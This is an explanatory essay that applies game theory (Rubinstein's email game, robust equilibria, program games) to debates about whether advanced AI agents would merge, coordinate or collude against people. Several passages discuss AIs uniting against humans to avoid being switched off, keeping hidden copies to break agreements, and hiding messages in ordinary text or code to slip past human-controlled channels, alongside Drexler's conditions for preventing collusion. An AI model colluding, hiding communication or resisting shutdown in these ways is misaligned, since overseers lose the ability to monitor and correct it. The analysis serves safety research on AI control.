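# How Fragile Game-Theoretic Predictions Bear on Arguments about Coordinating AI Agents

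## What game theory assumes about players' knowledge of each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists use it to predict how firms set prices, and computer scientists use it to study how the parts of a network share work. AI safety researchers use it to predict how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) will behave toward one another. Some expect such agents to coordinate easily and keep their commitments to each other, while others expect them to fail. A particular worry is *collusion*, meaning coordination that serves the agents and defeats the purpose of the arrangement people placed them in.

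Every game-theoretic prediction assumes something about what the agents know of one another, though writers often leave the assumption unstated. The usual assumption, a very strong one, is that each agent knows the others' options and aims, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. If the agents are slightly less sure of each other, some predictions barely change and others reverse. Game theorists call the first kind *robust*. A single two-player game can show both.

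### A coordination game

Two players simultaneously choose whether to act or wait. The state is either good or bad. In the good state, each player gains M if both act, and a player who acts alone loses L. In the bad state, a player who acts loses L whatever the other does. A player who waits always gets 0. If M is 1 and L is 2, the payoffs in the good state are as follows, with Player 1's first in each pair.

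| | Player 2 acts | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 acts | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Player 1 waits | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing her choice while the others keep theirs. Leaving aside random choices, the table has two equilibria, one where both players act and one where both wait. Both are strict, meaning that if only one player switches, she ends up worse off.

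A player's better choice depends on how likely she thinks the other player is to act. If she puts that probability at q, acting earns her qM − (1 − q)L on average. This is positive only when q exceeds L/(L + M), which is two thirds with these numbers.

Now suppose it is *common knowledge* that the state is good, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. It is then an equilibrium for both players to act. It is also an equilibrium for both to wait, but both players are better off if they both act.

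A *game of incomplete information* drops the assumption of common knowledge. Each player receives a private signal, and what a player privately knows and believes makes up her *type*. The *information structure* specifies which signals each player receives and how the signals depend on the facts and on each other. An equilibrium assigns every type the choice that is best given what a player of that type believes about the other player.

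A *higher-order belief* is a belief about what another player believes, including what he believes about one's own beliefs. Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, a survey of this literature, give a small example that is easy to put into numbers. In 98 cases out of 100, Player 1 knows that Player 2 is an ordinary player. In one case Player 2 is ordinary but Player 1 cannot tell, and in the remaining case Player 2 will take a fixed action no matter what, and again Player 1 cannot tell. An ordinary Player 2 does not know which of 99 cases he is in. So even when Player 1 is certain that Player 2 is ordinary, she knows that he sees a 1 in 99 chance that she is unsure, and that if she were unsure, she would consider both kinds of player equally likely. His doubt about whether she is certain can change what she should do, even when she has no doubt about the facts.

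### The email game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game, or *email game*, the example on which most later work builds. It descends from an older computer science puzzle about two generals who can win a battle only by attacking together, and who can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Morris and Shin (1996) present the game as a story about generals in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, and the version below does the same, with similar payoffs.

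Only Player 1 observes whether the state is good or bad. It is bad with probability d = 0.1. If it is good, Player 1's computer automatically sends a message to Player 2's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one fails to arrive. Every message has the same probability of failing, e = 0.01. Both players then see how many messages their own computers have sent and choose an action.

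In the bad state Player 1 waits, because acting would cost her 2 for certain.

If Player 2 has received no message, either the state is bad, which has probability d, or the state is good and the first message was lost, which has probability (1 − d)e. He therefore believes the state is bad with probability d/(d + (1 − d)e), or about 0.92. Acting would lose him 1.75 on average even if Player 1 always acted in the good state, so he waits.

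Next comes Player 1 when she knows the state is good, has sent one message and has heard nothing back. Either her message failed, with probability (1 − d)e, or it arrived and the reply failed, with probability (1 − d)(1 − e)e. The factor (1 − d)e is common to both, so the probability that her own message failed is

1 / (1 + (1 − e)) = 1 / (2 − e).

This is more than one half for every e above zero, since a message has to get through before its reply can fail. With e at 0.01 it is 0.5025. If her message failed, Player 2 has received nothing, and such a Player 2 waits. The most that acting can earn her on average is therefore

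((1 − e)M − L) / (2 − e),

which comes to −0.51. She waits, although she knows for a fact that the state is good.

If Player 2 has received one message and heard nothing after his reply, he makes the same calculation. His reply failed with probability 1/(2 − e), and in that case Player 1 has sent one message without an answer and waits, so Player 2 waits too. The same step repeats for any number of messages. According to *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game* (Takamiya and Tanaka, 2006), if each computer has sent 17 messages, then both players know the state is good, both know that both know it, and so on through 33 levels. Both players still wait, though Rubinstein, whom Takamiya and Tanaka quote, found it hard to imagine a player seeing 17 on the screen and playing safe when L is only slightly above M.

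Making the messages more reliable does not help unless e falls to exactly zero, in which case acting together in the good state is an equilibrium. Even if e is only one in a million, acting together is no longer an equilibrium, and neither player ever acts.

### What the unraveling depends on

Every step of the argument after Player 2's first depends on the size of L. If L is 0.5 and everything else is unchanged, a Player 1 who has sent one message and heard nothing still faces a 0.5025 probability that it failed. If Player 2 acts whenever he has received a message, acting earns her (0.99 − 0.5)/1.99, or about 0.25 on average, so she acts. Once Player 2 has a message, he knows that the state is good and that Player 1 will act, so he acts too. Without a message he still waits, since acting would lose him at least 0.38. These choices form an equilibrium in which the players act together with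 probability (1 − d)(1 − e), or 0.891. The argument fails whenever L is below (1 − e)M. However, it is still an equilibrium for both players always to wait, so a small L makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it.

The unraveling also needs a starting point, a type of player who is certain to wait. In the game above it is Player 1 in the bad state. (Under Rubinstein's original payoffs, waiting is only weakly better for her there, and his result covers the equilibria in which she waits.) Such a type can be extremely rare. In the 2020 survey, Kajii and Morris work through a variant with the same gain of 1 and loss of 2 in which the state is never bad, but Player 1 always waits if she has received exactly k messages. This leads the players at neighbouring message counts to wait, then their neighbours, and the waiting spreads along the chain in both directions until no one acts. If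 that type is removed, an equilibrium exists in which everybody acts at every message count. For k = 500 and e = 0.01, the type occurs less than once in a million plays.

The outcome also depends on whether the players follow a fixed rule or decide for themselves as messages arrive. If Player 1 always acts when the state is good and Player 2 always acts after receiving a message, they succeed with probability 0.891, the same as when L is small. This probability approaches the 0.9 of perfect communication as e falls to zero. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, Player 1's average payoff under the rule is 0.873. The rule fails when players choose for themselves because Player 1 would rather wait if she hears no reply, even though waiting then raises her average payoff by only 0.009. Once Player 2 expects her to wait, she loses the entire 0.873.

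Morris and Shin conclude from this that coordination should be easier in computer systems than in markets, because processors typically follow the protocol their designers wrote, whereas people in a market act on their own interests. An AI agent that executes a fixed policy resembles the processor, but one that reconsiders after each message what would best serve its goal is in the position of Player 1. The more exactly such an agent reasons, the further it follows the chain of reasoning.

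The chain also requires that the players trust each other's reasoning. Takamiya and Tanaka separate two kinds of knowledge that the standard analysis does not distinguish, knowledge that the state is good and knowledge that both players are rational. They prove that rational players can both act only if their knowledge of the state has more levels than their knowledge of each other's rationality, provided that it is common knowledge that Player 1 waits in the bad state. If rationality is common knowledge, knowledge of the state cannot have more levels, and Rubinstein's result still holds. If rationality is known to only ten levels, for example, 17 messages each way may be enough for both to act, but they may not be. In one of the paper's examples, Player 2 has a negligible probability of being irrational, so knowledge of rationality fails at the first level, yet ordinary players still never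 act.

Coarse reasoning has a similar effect. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, studies players who do not carry out every step of the induction and who lump some message counts together. Suppose that Player 2 can tell none, one and two messages apart but treats three or more as "many". When he sees "many", the chance that Player 1 never got a reply to her third message is only e, so he acts if e is below M/(L + M), which is one third here. Player 1 acts once she gets that reply, because she then knows that he has seen "many". The less precise count makes the players better off, because they act together nearly every time the state is good. Their average payoff also changes smoothly with e.

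How players communicate also matters, though less than one might hope. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that coordination still fails with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that a mediator who informs both players symmetrically can prevent this failure.

### Which equilibria survive small doubts

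The two values of L suggest that the outcome depends on which action is *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that is better when the other player is equally likely to take either. Acting then earns (M − L)/2 on average, so acting is risk-dominant when M is larger than L, and waiting is risk-dominant when L is larger. Risk dominance matters in the email game because a player who hears no reply faces nearly even odds, 0.5025 to 0.4975.

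Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, introduced a finer measure that also applies to games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is *p-dominant* if each player's part in it is her best choice whenever she believes there is at least a probability p that the others will play theirs. A lower p means that players need less confidence in each other. If each player gains 1 when both act and loses 2 when she acts alone, both acting is p-dominant only if p is at least two thirds, while both waiting is p-dominant if p is at least one third.

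Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, used this measure to identify which equilibria survive small doubts about payoffs. They call an equilibrium robust if *every* game of incomplete information whose payoffs are almost always those of the original game has an equilibrium with nearly the same overall behaviour. This is a severe test, because the payoffs in the rare remaining cases may be anything and the players' signals may depend on one another in any way. Their main positive result is that an equilibrium is robust if it is p-dominant and the players' values of p add up to less than one. Almost all games with two players and two actions have exactly one robust equilibrium, and if there are two equilibria without random choices, the risk-dominant one is robust. In the game above, the players' values of p are one third each for waiting and two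 thirds each for acting, so only waiting is robust.

The reason is a link between how likely a fact is and what players believe about each other's beliefs. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the working version of the article, circulated under the same title, Kajii and Morris (1995) prove that if the players' values of p add up to less than one, a fact that is very likely to be true is also very likely to be common p-belief, whatever signals the players receive. Suppose that the ordinary payoffs hold with probability 0.99. For p of one third, the probability that this is common p-belief is then at least 0.98. In those cases each player can count on the others waiting with probability at least one third, which is all that waiting requires. If the values of p add up to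 one or more, a fact can be arbitrarily close to certain and never be common p-belief. In the email game with e at 0.01, the good state becomes common one-third-belief as soon as the first message arrives, but it never becomes common two-thirds-belief, however many messages follow.

The proof assumes that the players start from the same prior probabilities, and Kajii and Morris give an example in which the link fails when the players' priors differ. Agents trained separately by different developers may not share the same priors.

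Adding players makes the test harder for risky coordination to pass. Suppose ten players each gain M only if all ten act, and a player who acts when anyone else waits loses L. Acting is p-dominant for p of at least L/(L + M), and the sum of this threshold over the ten players is less than one only if M is more than nine times L, whereas with two players M only has to be larger than L.

Some games have no robust equilibrium. In one that Kajii and Morris construct, three players are arranged in a circle, and each can either take a safe payment of 1/4 or choose heads or tails and try to differ from the next player. A player who chooses heads or tails wins 1 by differing, loses 1 by matching, and gets nothing if the next player took the safe payment. The only Nash equilibrium is for all three to play safe, and it is strict. Yet if there is a rare case in which one player is sure to choose heads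 and another is sure to choose tails, the players' signals can be arranged so that the effect spreads to every other case and nobody ever plays safe. The players' average payoff then approaches 1/3 each as the rare case becomes rarer, which is more than the safe payment. An analyst who used the safe equilibrium to predict that the players would not reach a jointly profitable pattern would therefore be wrong, even though the description of the game was right almost all the time.

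These failures need long chains of related signals. If the number of possible situations has a fixed limit while the doubt shrinks towards zero, or if the players' signals are independent of each other, every strict equilibrium survives, including both players acting in the game above. Kajii and Morris point out that independence removes any interesting question about higher-order beliefs, because a player then learns nothing from her own signal about what another has seen. They also prove that an equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only *correlated equilibrium*, that is, the only stable pattern of play even when players may base their choices on related private signals. This is true of matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the faces match and the other if they differ. Its equilibrium survives only as an average across all situations. Each pair of faces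 still comes up about a quarter of the time, but in one of the paper's examples the players' signals fully determine their choices every time.

Coordination depends even more on common knowledge when there are many ways to coordinate. Morris and Shin consider players who choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match one another, but some choices are better for everyone than others. If the players have common knowledge of which choice is best, they can settle on it each time. If they have only common p-belief, for any p below one, the only equilibrium is a fixed convention that doesn't depend on which choice is best.

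How well a prediction holds up also depends on what counts as a small doubt. Kajii and Morris count a doubt as small only if the original payoffs hold almost all the time. In 2007 the economists Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that, if players can doubt a rich enough range of payoffs, any action that common knowledge of rationality allows a player can become her only rational choice after a slight change in her beliefs. The change can be as small as one likes, through as many levels of belief as one likes.

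### Three questions for any prediction about agents

A claim that AI agents will coordinate, collude or keep a commitment, or that they will be unable to, can be examined in the same way as the email game, by checking whether the prediction still holds after a small change in what the agents know about each other.

1. What must the agents believe about one another's beliefs? In the email game it is not enough that both players know the state is good. If L exceeds M, they can act together only if that fact is common knowledge or comes close to it, in the sense of common p-belief with a high p.

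2. Does the prediction bend or jump when that requirement is weakened a little? Players who follow a fixed rule succeed slightly less often as messages become slightly less reliable, so the prediction bends. Players who choose for themselves, and who stand to lose more than they gain, go from acting whenever the state is good to never acting, and the prediction jumps.

3. What holds whatever the agents believe? A Player 1 who knows that the state is bad waits, whatever she believes about Player 2 and his beliefs, because acting costs her L regardless of what he does. Where no single action is best in this way there may still be limits on what the agents can do jointly, and *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a description of all the behaviour that some information structure could produce, is the tool for finding them.

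## The claim that advanced AI systems will coordinate better than people

Many writers on AI risk expect advanced AI systems to coordinate more easily, and in larger numbers, than people can. If they are right, plans that rely on AI systems to monitor each other, or on rival systems to restrain each other, may not work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, made an early version of the argument about AIs that merge.

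### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about the future of AI, Dai (2008) compares two AIs with two corporations that want to cooperate. The corporations can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep making sure that the people who run the new company serve its owners.

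Dai thinks merging would be much more attractive for AIs. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and then give it all their information and assets. They would have to check the third AI only once, while building it, which Dai considers much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party verifying the change. Dai points out that this process could stop when two groups remain, because nobody is left to be the third party.

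If the argument is right, there is less reason to hope, as some people do, that AIs will need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves and that the same laws will protect humans. Some safety measures may also put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that does not, and so may lose out to AIs that can merge.

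In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, applied the idea to a world with twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) that have different goals. He expected them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post, argues that it is hard to predict how long AIs will take to adopt anything like a single utility function, since developers will probably not select for that skill, and that people may have some bargaining power in the meantime.

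Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, oversee the construction of a third AI together, or merge. They discuss these possibilities in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, people could not join in, because people could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether there will be several comparable AIs.

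AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which three companies are within a month of each other in the race to build advanced AI. A comment in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a discussion of the scenario, describes an AI called Consensus-1 that enforces a treaty and ownership rights with a robotic police force. The rival AIs stay separate and merge only enforcement.

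These arguments rely on different advantages that AIs might have over people: readable code, explicit goals, a shared origin, better channels of communication and better reasoning. Each requires the AIs to know something different about one another.

### How confident each side must be

Merging is risky because each AI must hand over control to a shared successor without being sure that the other will. Suppose that A and B each control 50 units of resources. If both hand over, the successor gets the equivalent of 120 units, because A and B no longer need to guard against each other, and it divides them equally between their goals. If only A hands over, the successor gets just A's 50 units and still divides them equally.

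| | B hands over | B keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 60, 60 | 25, 75 |
| A keeps control | 75, 25 | 50, 50 |

Each side does better by keeping control whatever the other does, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Even if one side were certain that the other would hand over control, it would still do better by keeping its own.

The AIs can avoid the dilemma by building a successor that serves only one side if the other has not handed over. A side that hands over alone then still has 50 units working for its own goal, so it loses nothing by handing over, and it gains 10 if the other side does the same. Neither side needs to predict what the other will do, but both need to be sure that the successor works as agreed and can detect whether each side has really handed over.

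In practice the handover might leave a side exposed for a while. Say that a side that hands over alone loses 20, and that the other side captures g of this. If A believes that B will hand over with probability q, A should do so when

q(10 − g) > 20(1 − q), or q > 20/(30 − g).

If B captures nothing, A must be more than two thirds confident. If B captures 5, the threshold rises to 0.8, and if B captures 10 or more, no level of confidence is enough. With g at zero, this is the coordination game of the previous section with every payoff ten times as large, so keeping control is risk-dominant and the only outcome robust to small doubts. If g stays at zero but the loss from exposure is 5 instead of 20, the threshold falls to one third and merging becomes the robust outcome.

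Handing over in instalments can reduce the amount at risk, but whether this helps depends on when the gains arrive. Suppose there are ten instalments, a side that sends one alone loses 2, and each side checks that the other's instalment has arrived before sending the next. If the whole gain of 10 comes at the end, a side that expects the later steps to succeed needs to be only one-sixth confident at each step that the other will send. If each instalment brings a gain of 1, sending the last one risks 2 to gain 1, so the required confidence is two thirds again. A side that expects the last instalment to fail needs the same confidence at the ninth, and this reasoning can extend back to the first.

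Dai (2008) realised two months after his first message, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, that even a perfectly safe handover does not guarantee a merger. He imagines two AIs, one that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and another that gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Suppose a merged AI would succeed with probability 0.55 if it tried for paperclips and 0.50 if it tried for staples. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always try for paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. The staple AI might accept a successor that flipped a coin to choose the goal, but the expected total would then be 0.525 instead of 0.55, so a successor that maximised the sum would not flip the coin. The two AIs could weight their utilities so that the successor was indifferent between the goals, but then the smallest change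 in the odds would make it always pursue the same one.

In Dai's other example, two AIs with different prior beliefs find a safe whose contents each values at 3. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each could spend on something else worth 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45, expect 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge. Dai concludes that AIs may sometimes agree only on a successor that standard decision theory would call irrational.

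### Networks without a readable goal

Today's AI systems are trained neural networks, and they may not have a utility function that anyone could extract and average. Their aims, if they have stable ones, may be spread over billions of numerical weights. A sceptic can therefore say that AIs coordinating by reading each other's weights would be like people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans.

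One reply from defenders of the merger argument is that the values don't have to be written down. A successor could run both networks, have each score a possible outcome, and add the scores. But the scores have no common scale, so the AIs would still have to agree on weights. And an AI that could not look inside the other's network could not tell whether the other was exaggerating its scores. Another reply is that AIs that improve themselves will come to represent their goals explicitly, because this protects them from manipulation and from gradual changes in their values.

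The most important reply is that two AIs can merge without explicit utility functions, by bargaining over what a new AI should value and then building it together. People do something loosely similar when they raise children, and noble families used to arrange marriages to end conflicts. But people usually keep their property as long as they can, while merging AIs would hand theirs to the new AI immediately.

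This reply removes the need for explicit goals, but it requires the AIs to know how to build a system that reliably has the values they choose, which people do not yet know how to do. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* assumes that superintelligences would solve this problem and could then create a successor with a weighted sum of their values. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The paper concedes that each AI might try to sabotage the successor during construction, and suggests that cryptography might let the parties approve the new AI only if it has the values they agreed on.

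This can work only if the AIs have a reliable way to check the successor. Each must be confident enough, by the thresholds above, that the successor is sound and that the other side is satisfied too, but they do not need common knowledge that it is sound. Weak AIs might fail at this where superintelligent ones succeed, so the argument is more convincing for the distant case than for systems that resemble current ones.

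### Partners who renege, hide or seize

Agreements between people depend partly on people having bodies. People can't easily hide from a government, so the government can punish someone who breaks a promise. An AI that can copy itself to any computer in the world may find it much easier to break an agreement and disappear.

Enforcement can fail even when both sides agree about the facts. Suppose it is common knowledge that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B unless it shows a ten. But if it shows a ten, A could attack anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could then take the compensation back.

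The merger is meant to solve this problem, since a side that has handed everything over has nothing left to attack with. But a hidden copy with some resources of its own would be in the position of the player who keeps control while the other hands it over. Such a copy raises g in the calculation above, and once g reaches 10 the merger is no longer worth attempting. So each side has to watch the construction of the successor and also check that the other has kept nothing back anywhere, which is a much larger task than the one Dai described in 2008.

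### Copies and near-copies

AIs may also coordinate easily because they are copies of one model or were trained in similar ways. Similar training is weak evidence, since people also resemble each other closely and still fail to cooperate. Exact copies are a stronger case. If billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann worked for different people, one person might expect the copies to agree that they should be in charge, while a sceptic would expect most of them to side with the group of people they worked for.

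Two copies of an AI system can coordinate without common knowledge or a way to inspect each other if they are in the same position and receive the same information. Their similar dispositions lead them to make the same choice, so if each understands this, it can compare the result of both acting with the result of both waiting.

In the email game, though, the two players are never in the same position. One copy knows that the state is good and has heard no reply, while the other may have received nothing. The same program can act differently in these two situations, and if it reasons step by step, it will wait in both. Copies escape the unraveling if they are not only alike but also commit to a rule for all positions before they know which one they will occupy.

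### Which channels help

*A common sense case* relies mainly on better communication among the AIs. It compares them to two colonial powers that hate each other more than they hate the tribe whose land they want. The tribe offers to help one power against the other. But the two powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, so they hear about the scheme, make counter-offers, and reach a deal that excludes the tribe.

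This argument requires only more rounds of negotiation, not common knowledge or mind-reading. It explains well why people might be left out of a bargain between AIs, but explains less well why the AIs would keep it. The European powers, for example, divided up much of the world between them but kept fighting each other.

A more reliable channel does not restore coordination in the email game either, but arranging the messages differently helps. The examples below use the previous section's numbers: the good state has probability 0.9, each message fails with probability 0.01, and a player gains 1 if both act and loses 2 if she acts alone.

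Suppose that the computers stop after N messages. Whoever sends the last one expects no answer, so she learns nothing from silence and can be 99% sure that her message arrived, well above the two thirds she needs. It is now an equilibrium for both players to act if all N messages arrive, and they act together with probability 0.9 × 0.99^N. This is 0.891 for a single message, 0.814 for ten and 0.329 for a hundred. A player whose exchange breaks off earlier still waits, for the same reason as before, so each extra confirmation adds a chance of failure. As N grows without limit, the probability falls to zero, which is Rubinstein's result.

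If Player 2 can choose whether to confirm, both players can expect that he won't. Player 1 then learns nothing from his silence, and they again act together with probability 0.891. But the players could also come to expect ten messages and refuse to act without them, and neither could change this habit alone.

Suppose that neither player observes the state, and a third party messages both of them when the state is good. If the message reaches either both players or neither, its arrival is common knowledge. If each copy can fail separately, a player who receives one can still be 99% sure that the other player did too, and they act together with probability 0.882.

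Under any of these arrangements, the result changes only gradually with the failure rate, so an engineer can improve the result by making the channel more reliable.

Delay is less of a problem than loss, although the traditional definition of common knowledge suggests otherwise. Suppose a message always arrives after either one or two seconds, and the receiver does not know when it was sent. Two seconds after sending it, the sender is certain the receiver has it. But he may have only just received it, and for all he knows, she may have sent it one second ago and not yet be certain. Each further layer of knowledge takes more time, so by that definition the content never becomes common knowledge.

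Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, avoid this conclusion by defining common knowledge in terms of what each player knows when a particular event happens to her, instead of what everyone knows at one instant. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew, and so on without end. Common knowledge in this sense is possible if, in every case, either both events happen at some time or neither ever does.

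The paper's main example has two generals who want to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive within one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the traditional definition, they do not have common knowledge before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. Yet it is an equilibrium for the first general to prepare when she sends the emissary and for the second to prepare when the emissary arrives.

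Gonczarowski and Moses note that their definition does not make coordination possible in the email game, where a message can be sent but not received. If a failed attack carries only a finite loss, players can coordinate using common p-belief, defined around events in the same way. Better channels therefore help AIs coordinate if they guarantee delivery, or if they make delivery likely enough without adding an endless series of confirmations. Faster channels help only if a deadline is near.

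### Whether common knowledge is the right requirement

A more radical view is that common knowledge is the wrong requirement for coordination. A fact is common knowledge only if everyone is certain that it is, so any doubt rules it out. In practice there is always some doubt, and people coordinate anyway. Suppose one general writes "I will attack at noon" and then attacks. If 99% of messages arrive and the other general believes what he reads, both do well to follow the plan. Common p-belief describes their situation better than common knowledge does.

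On this view, the email game is evidence against the usual theory of rationality. Two friends can still meet for dinner even if their messaging app shows when each has read the other's messages. If the theory implies that they can't, something is wrong with it.

One possible mistake is to assume that the players follow each other's reasoning through every step. Suppose two people each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets $10 more, with no bonus for a tie. Each wants to go slightly below the other, so common knowledge of rationality leads both to name zero. People do better because each is unsure how low the other will go. Similarly, each player in the email game wants only slightly more confirmation than the other, and if neither knows how much the other wants, they may often coordinate.

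This defence weakens as agents know each other better, which is awkward for the claim that AIs will coordinate better than people. If AIs can predict one another more accurately than people can, they lose some of the uncertainty that keeps cooperation between people from unravelling.

The agents could also compare whole rules before they start. The fixed rule of the previous section, under which Player 2 acts after any message, gives Players 1 and 2 average payoffs of 0.970 and 0.990 in the good state. If Player 1 waits unless she gets a reply, the payoffs change to 0.980 and 0.960. Player 2 then does better if he also waits for an answer to his reply, which changes the payoffs to 0.951 and 0.970. Both players are now worse off than under the first rule. Agents that could examine each other's reasoning might see this and agree to keep the first rule. AIs may be able to do so where people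 cannot. But Player 1 would still rather wait when she gets no reply, so the agents need a way to bind themselves to the rule.

Better reasoning alone therefore does not settle what AIs will do. *A common sense case* argues that superintelligences would converge on the same methods of reasoning, since there is one best action for a given situation and goal. Each could then predict the others by consulting its own reasoning, and they could conspire without exchanging a message. To do this, they would need similar dispositions and something close to common knowledge of them, because each AI has to expect the others to rely on the resemblance. They would also need a reason to pick the better equilibrium, since two perfect predictors that both wait are also predicting each other correctly.

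### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects the assumption that highly capable AI systems will inevitably collude against people. He repeats the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which includes comments from 2025. He lists conditions that make collusion easier and opposite conditions that make it harder.

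| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that survives some refusals | A plan that any refusal defeats |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe |
| Common knowledge of these conditions | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

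Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to choose most of the conditions on the right anyway. To get good answers, they would have several different systems make proposals and others look for faults. To get stable results, they would use fixed models that do not remember earlier questions. Systems that nobody trusts individually could then still give trustworthy answers, because the others might expose any system that tried to deceive people. The argument requires only that developers can build some useful groups of AIs that are safe.

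Yudkowsky answers that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, they will find a way, perhaps by simulating one another and cooperating when they expect enough cooperation in return. Drexler replies that a claim this sweeping needs something like a theorem to support it.

Giving AIs opposed aims is also harder than it looks. Two AIs with unrelated goals would both prefer an even chance of controlling the future to being switched off, so they have a reason to unite against people who might switch them off. This reason disappears only if their goals are almost exactly opposite. However, an AI that expects its partner to turn on it later might prefer to ally with people.

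AI systems may be able to pass secret messages through channels that people control. According to *A common sense case*, superintelligences could hide messages in the phrasing of ordinary text or in odd programming habits, and people might not be able to detect them. Language models also learn from much of the same text, which makes it difficult to give them different histories or keep them ignorant of their situation.

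Having more systems helps only in combination with the second row of the table. Suppose that ten systems consider colluding, that each thinks every other will join with probability 0.9, independently, and that each again gains 1 from success and loses 2 from failure. If the plan needs all ten, the probability that the other nine all join is only 0.39, well below the two thirds that would make joining worthwhile, so each system stays out. If the plan needs any six of the ten, the probability that at least five of the others join is 0.999, so each system joins. Dictators seem to understand this, since they often keep their inner circle small to stop a rebel from finding enough allies for a coup.

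Drexler's conditions therefore work best when a single honest system can expose the others and when developers control what each system sees and remembers. A developer who runs many instances of one model for days, with notes and shared files, has chosen the left-hand option in most rows of the table.

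## Programs that can read each other exactly

Agents that agree on a rule still need a way to bind themselves to it. One way is for each agent to delegate its decision to a program that can read the other agents' programs before acting. Dai's AIs would check code to merge, but programs that read each other may be able to cooperate while staying separate. Most of the theory covers the extreme case in which each program receives the other's complete and correct text. The main example in this theory is the prisoner's dilemma.

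### From choosing actions to choosing programs

The payoffs below are a standard version of the dilemma, with Player 1's first in each pair.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. As with the two AIs that could hand over control, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting *dominates* cooperating. Player 1 can see this without knowing anything about Player 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only correlated equilibrium, so by the result of Kajii and Morris it is robust to small doubts about the payoffs. Getting the players to cooperate therefore requires changing the game.

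In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and returns an action, and the players get the payoffs in the table. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. He started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

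Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium. But a player who changes her program may change what the other program does, so always defecting is no longer a dominant strategy.

### Cooperating only with an identical text

The simplest cooperative program, a copy-checker, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copy-checkers cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's copy-checker defects, so the player who submitted the different program gets at most 0.

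Tennenholtz used the same device to prove a *folk theorem*, a result that describes all the payoffs equilibria can produce. A combination of average payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, and each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 0. To support such a combination, each player submits a program that plays its part if the other program's text is the expected one and otherwise punishes the other player.

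This allows some lopsided outcomes. If Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates half the time, their average payoffs are 0.5 and 2.5. Both are above 0, so some program equilibrium produces them. The players therefore have to agree in advance on both the outcome and the exact text of their programs.

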